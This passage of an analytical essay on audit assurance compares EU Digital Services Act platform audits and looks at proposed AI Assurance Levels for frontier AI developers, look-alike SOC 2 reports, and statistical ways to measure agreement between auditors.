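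Publishing the benchmarks helps readers compare platforms' promises even though the conclusions are identical. They can see, for example, that one platform allows itself 72 hours and another a week. Comparison is harder when nobody defines the term. Article 38 requires platforms to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep users' choice of this option. EY did not raise the issue because, according to Holznagel, its criteria never addressed whether the choice had to be effective.

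### The second round

The second-round reports were somewhat easier to compare, because most auditors now included a table of their conclusions on each duty. KPMG, which carries out some of these audits, still found that auditors disclosed their testing methods inconsistently.

Negative conclusions fell from 11 per cent of the total in the first round to 6 per cent in the second, which had none on recommender systems. These figures don't show whether platforms improved, because the second round included four new platforms and auditors withheld some conclusions. Wikipedia kept the same auditor but went from having no negative conclusions to having the highest share of any platform. The conclusions alone don't show how much of that increase came from changes at Wikipedia and how much from changes in how the auditor assessed it.

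X comes closest to a test of how two firms audit the same platform. In the first round of audits, its auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative conclusions on X's compliance with its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections or to minors. No other auditor did so for any platform, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). FTI found, for example, that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system affected these risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and hired BDO for the next audit.

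The Commission was already investigating X over these duties. BDO belongs to an industry group with EY, Deloitte and KPMG, and followed the group's guidance that auditors should in many cases give no conclusion on a duty under investigation. The group reasons that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the Act. An auditor can almost never rule out that someone else has better evidence, and readers especially want an independent view when a regulator suspects a breach.

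FTI and BDO examined different periods and disagreed about whether to give a conclusion, so they did not contradict each other about X. A reader who saw only that the negative conclusions were gone from the later report could easily think that X had improved.

The investigations also affected overall opinions inconsistently. KPMG reports that BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, although none of BDO's conclusions on individual duties was negative. EY had the same problem with Facebook and Instagram but gave no overall opinion. The regulation provides for a negative opinion only where at least one conclusion is negative, so BDO's opinion is hard to reconcile with it. KPMG's account is not entirely consistent, since it elsewhere names Snapchat and Stripchat as the only platforms without negative conclusions, which would mean X had at least one.

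### Whether the assurance framework held

Brown reads these audits as evidence that the assurance framework worked and only the technical criteria were missing. Much of the record supports this reading. Auditors from competing firms used a shared vocabulary and gave a conclusion on each duty, which is why researchers could compare their reports. The four reports that Solarova and colleagues studied all followed ISAE 3000. Brown's claim that the Commission explicitly benchmarked its method to that standard goes a little too far, because the regulation's articles and recitals never name it. In the report template, auditors are only asked to state which standards they applied. But terms such as reasonable assurance and detection risk make the similarity to ISAE 3000 obvious.

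The evidence that technical criteria are missing is even stronger. In its YouTube report, EY declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithmic systems. Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte. A reader could mistake a positive conclusion on recommender systems for assurance about how those systems behave, which the auditors excluded.

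Yet missing technical criteria can't explain all the differences between audits. Anyone with a phone can check whether a post's label is visible, but auditors tested that duty in very different ways. The disagreement over investigations was about when to give a conclusion, which is part of the framework itself. ISAE 3000 also requires criteria that lead different practitioners to reasonably consistent results. If auditors had applied that requirement strictly, they would have objected to undefined terms more often.

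In the auditors' defence, the law required an audit within a year, and refusing to work with vague duties would have left the public with no report. Chapman (2025) concludes in *From Ambiguity to Accountability* that the audits' effectiveness depends on which firm conducts them and how key terms are defined. Zornetta (2026) examined all 19 first-round reports in *Beyond Self-Reporting* and adds that platforms' differing formats and metrics make comparison harder. Brown is right about the largest gap, but the framework gave the reports a common form without making their conclusions comparable. Better measures of algorithms would need to come with firmer rules on disclosure and on when an auditor may stay silent.

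### Assurance levels for frontier AI

A label for the depth of an audit could show one of the hidden differences between reports. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable models. An audit's level is higher when the auditor has more access and relies less on the company's own claims.

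| Level | Access and evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company; mainly supports conclusions about a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements; covers risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
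| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's assumptions for granted and examines more of its systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level and scope, an auditor might need to interview staff and see a model's internals, training records and records of how the company allocates computing power. Under the proposal, auditors would also define their own measures instead of validating ones the company has chosen, which would avoid the problem with Facebook's benchmarks. They would state the assumptions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

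A level describes how far readers can trust the findings, not how safe the company is. An AAL-2 audit could find that a company's safeguards are poor while an AAL-1 audit of its competitor finds no problem, so the higher level is no reason to prefer the first company. METR's October review of Anthropic agreed with the company's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate, which shows why a report has to give the finding and the strength of the evidence separately.

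The scale also combines depth of evidence with breadth of subject, although the two can vary independently. Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 deepens the evidence and widens the subject from a system to a company. A narrow audit with 10,000 well-chosen tests may give better evidence of one model's error rate than a broad audit of the whole developer. Two audits at the same level may also use different tests and tolerances, as Northgate's and Harbour's did. An AAL would fill in the line on access and part of the line on boundary, but none of the others.

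Several of the proposal's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and would gain from more auditing, which is a reason to look closely at who sets the levels. However, a published scale is easier to criticise than the private terms on which developers now give evaluators access.

### Uniform and tailored reports

A shared template is the obvious way to make reports comparable, but auditors may reuse the contents along with the headings. In 2026 the AICPA warned about look-alike SOC 2 reports, including in an alert on peer review, the programme in which accountants check the work of other firms.

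Assurance reports can have similar wording even when the work behind them is sound. Two clients with the same controls should get similar descriptions, and SOC 2 reports would be harder to use if every practitioner used a different structure. Solarova and colleagues found EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram nearly identical in method and conclusions. Meta owns both platforms, which may explain some of the repetition, but a reader can't tell from the matching text how much EY tested each platform separately.

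A firm's test results are a better warning sign than the wording of its reports. Suppose a firm tests 25 software releases at each of 20 clients, and 1 per cent of all releases lack approval. The chance of finding no exceptions among the 500 is less than 1 per cent. If the firm reports none, its clients may be exceptionally careful, but someone should check its files.

Tailored reports have the opposite problem, in that they are informative but hard to compare. FTI ran readability tests on X's terms and conditions and disclosed its benchmark, so readers learned something specific about X, but they could compare X with Facebook only if EY had run the same tests on Facebook's. Holznagel sees some variety as useful, because auditors who interpret an unclear law differently can, like lower courts, help people work out what it should mean. But courts have appeals to settle their disagreements,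 and until the Commission settles those between auditors, a platform can switch to a firm whose interpretation it prefers.

A standard could combine approaches within a report by requiring a table with the eight lines from the lending example, plus the numerical result and its interval, and letting the practitioner explain the choices in prose. For SOC 2, where coverage of AI varies between practitioners, the table would at least show whether anyone had tested the model.

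The DSA audits suggest that the table must be in the published part of the report and that someone must check it. The regulation requires auditors to justify their sample sizes, but readers could find only one sample size in the eight audits Annabell compared. Platforms may remove confidential information before publication, but sample sizes are rarely trade secrets.

### Measuring agreement between auditors

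Even complete tables would not show whether two firms would reach the same conclusion about the same system. To measure that, several firms would have to audit one system over the same period without seeing each other's work. The two largest bodies of public reports, the DSA audits and New York's Local Law 144 reports, do not measure it, because the published comparisons cover auditors who worked on different systems or, in the case of X, on the same platform in different years.

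In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies' sustainability ratings of the same companies and found an average correlation of only 0.54. They attributed 56 per cent of the divergence to agencies measuring the same thing differently, 38 per cent to their covering different things, and 6 per cent to the weights they gave each topic. Ratings are not assurance opinions, but standard-setters could use a similar breakdown for AI audits to decide whether to work first on the tests or on what the audits cover.

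A standards body could build reference systems to test this. It might prepare three lending models whose true ratios are 0.95, 0.78 and 0.60, and ask ten firms whether each model meets a tolerance of 0.80. In one exercise, every firm would receive the same evidence, so any disagreement would come from judgement. In another, each firm would choose its own tests and sample. Testing laboratories already do something similar when an organiser sends them identical samples.

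The results would need careful reading, because auditors who usually give positive conclusions will often agree by chance. In the second DSA round, 79 per cent of conclusions were positive, 15 per cent positive with comments and 6 per cent negative. Two firms that handed out conclusions at random in those proportions would agree this often:

0.79² + 0.15² + 0.06² = 0.65

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. If two firms agreed on 80 per cent of duties, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or only 0.43.

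Firms can also agree with each other and still be wrong, as ten firms could if they all relied on the same faulty gender labels. Accuracy is easier to check with reference systems than with real ones because the organiser knows the true ratios. However, firms would know they were being tested and might assign their best people to the work.

Inspectors can examine ordinary work instead. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US listed companies. The nonprofit could revoke the accreditation of audit firms that do poor work, under standards the government approves. An inspector could open the files behind Northgate's report, find the 800 applications and the lender's spreadsheet, and ask why the practitioner thought they were enough, which the broker can't do however well the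 report is laid out.
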